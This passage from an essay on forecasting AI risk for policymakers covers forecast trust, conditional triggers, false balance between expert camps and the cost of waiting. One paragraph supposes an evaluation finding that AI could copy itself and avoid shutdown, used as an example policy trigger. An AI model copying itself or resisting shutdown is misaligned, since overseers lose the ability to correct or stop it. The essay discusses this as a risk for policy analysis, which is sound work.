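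Forecasting organisations admit they haven't solved this problem either. In the interview with Rodriguez, Karger says that policymakers can't easily rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and find it easier to trust analysts who describe the mechanisms behind a decision. He contrasts such forecasts with a retail sales index he helps produce at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Officials there use the index in their discussions because they can see exactly how it works.

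Karger still wants probabilities published as a starting point for debate. In congressional hearings on AI, people often assume that the risk is big enough to matter without giving a figure. If experts' and superforecasters' estimates were public, a witness could explain why their own estimate was higher or lower.

The institute's leaders also list fitting conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs among the field's main unsolved problems. They think forecasts work best alongside detailed research reports, ideally by several experts who disagree, but such reports often don't exist. They say the institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American national-security officials. Most of the details are confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether this help improved decisions.

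### Tying a decision to a crux

No government appears to have committed to act when a crux from one of these studies resolves. AI companies have come closest, with policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model shows a particular dangerous ability. But companies choose these triggers because the abilities look dangerous, and finding such an ability in a model wouldn't necessarily change a skeptic's mind.

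The 2023 results suggest how a government could choose a trigger that both camps accept. The median skeptic put the risk at 0.1%, but would raise it to 1% if METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Suppose a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 0.5%. Skeptics would oppose it today and support it after such a finding, while the concerned camp would support it either way.

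Both camps could therefore support a law that required the precaution only after the finding. The skeptics gave the finding a 1% chance, so they would expect the law to impose almost no burden on them. The concerned camp would prefer to act now, but might accept the law as better than none. They would risk the trigger coming too late, or the disaster happening in a way the evaluators weren't testing for.

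### Convenient camps, false balance and delay

A minister who wants to reject a precaution can quote the skeptics, and one who wants to adopt it can quote the concerned camp. Nobody seems to have tested how often officials do this when a report presents each camp separately, but the vaccine experiment shows how easily people find support for their existing views in a dispute. Pooling the experts' answers doesn't remove the temptation, since the minister could ask for whichever pooling formula gives the more convenient result.

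A better safeguard is to make officials write down the threshold before they see the forecasts, and then publish the weight they gave each camp. At a threshold of 5%, a minister who refused the precaution would have to defend giving the concerned camp a weight below 25%. Critics could argue about that weight and compare it with the one the minister used for the next decision.

Giving each camp a chart panel of the same size can also create false balance, making a fringe view look as common as a mainstream one. Research on climate change and vaccines suggests that telling readers where the weight of the evidence lies helps. Gustafson and Rice also cite two experiments in which researchers "inoculated" readers by preparing them in advance for misleading claims about climate science. This could remove the effect of a supposed dispute on how much certainty readers attributed to scientists.

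AI risk has no such settled answer to compare the two panels against. The best substitute is a separate survey of a broad sample of experts, which would also show how many hold views between the two camps.

Finally, a list of cruxes gives a government an excuse to wait. Even the best shared crux in the 2023 study was expected to narrow the gap only slightly, so a government that waited for it to be resolved would probably face nearly the same dispute afterwards.

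Waiting can still be worthwhile for a particular decision. Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and would prevent a loss of 100, and a study due in 2030 has a 10% chance of showing that the precaution is unnecessary. Waiting for the study saves half a unit on average (10% of 5). If the chance of disaster before 2030 is 1%, waiting also adds an expected loss of one unit, so it's better to act now. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only a tenth of a unit, so it's better to wait. The camps may also disagree about the chance of disaster before 2030, so a report should include each camp's forecast for the period before the crux resolves.

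A government that decides to wait for clearer evidence can limit the damage by setting a deadline and choosing in advance what it will do if the evidence is still unclear by then. It could also adopt the cheap measures immediately and postpone only the expensive ones.
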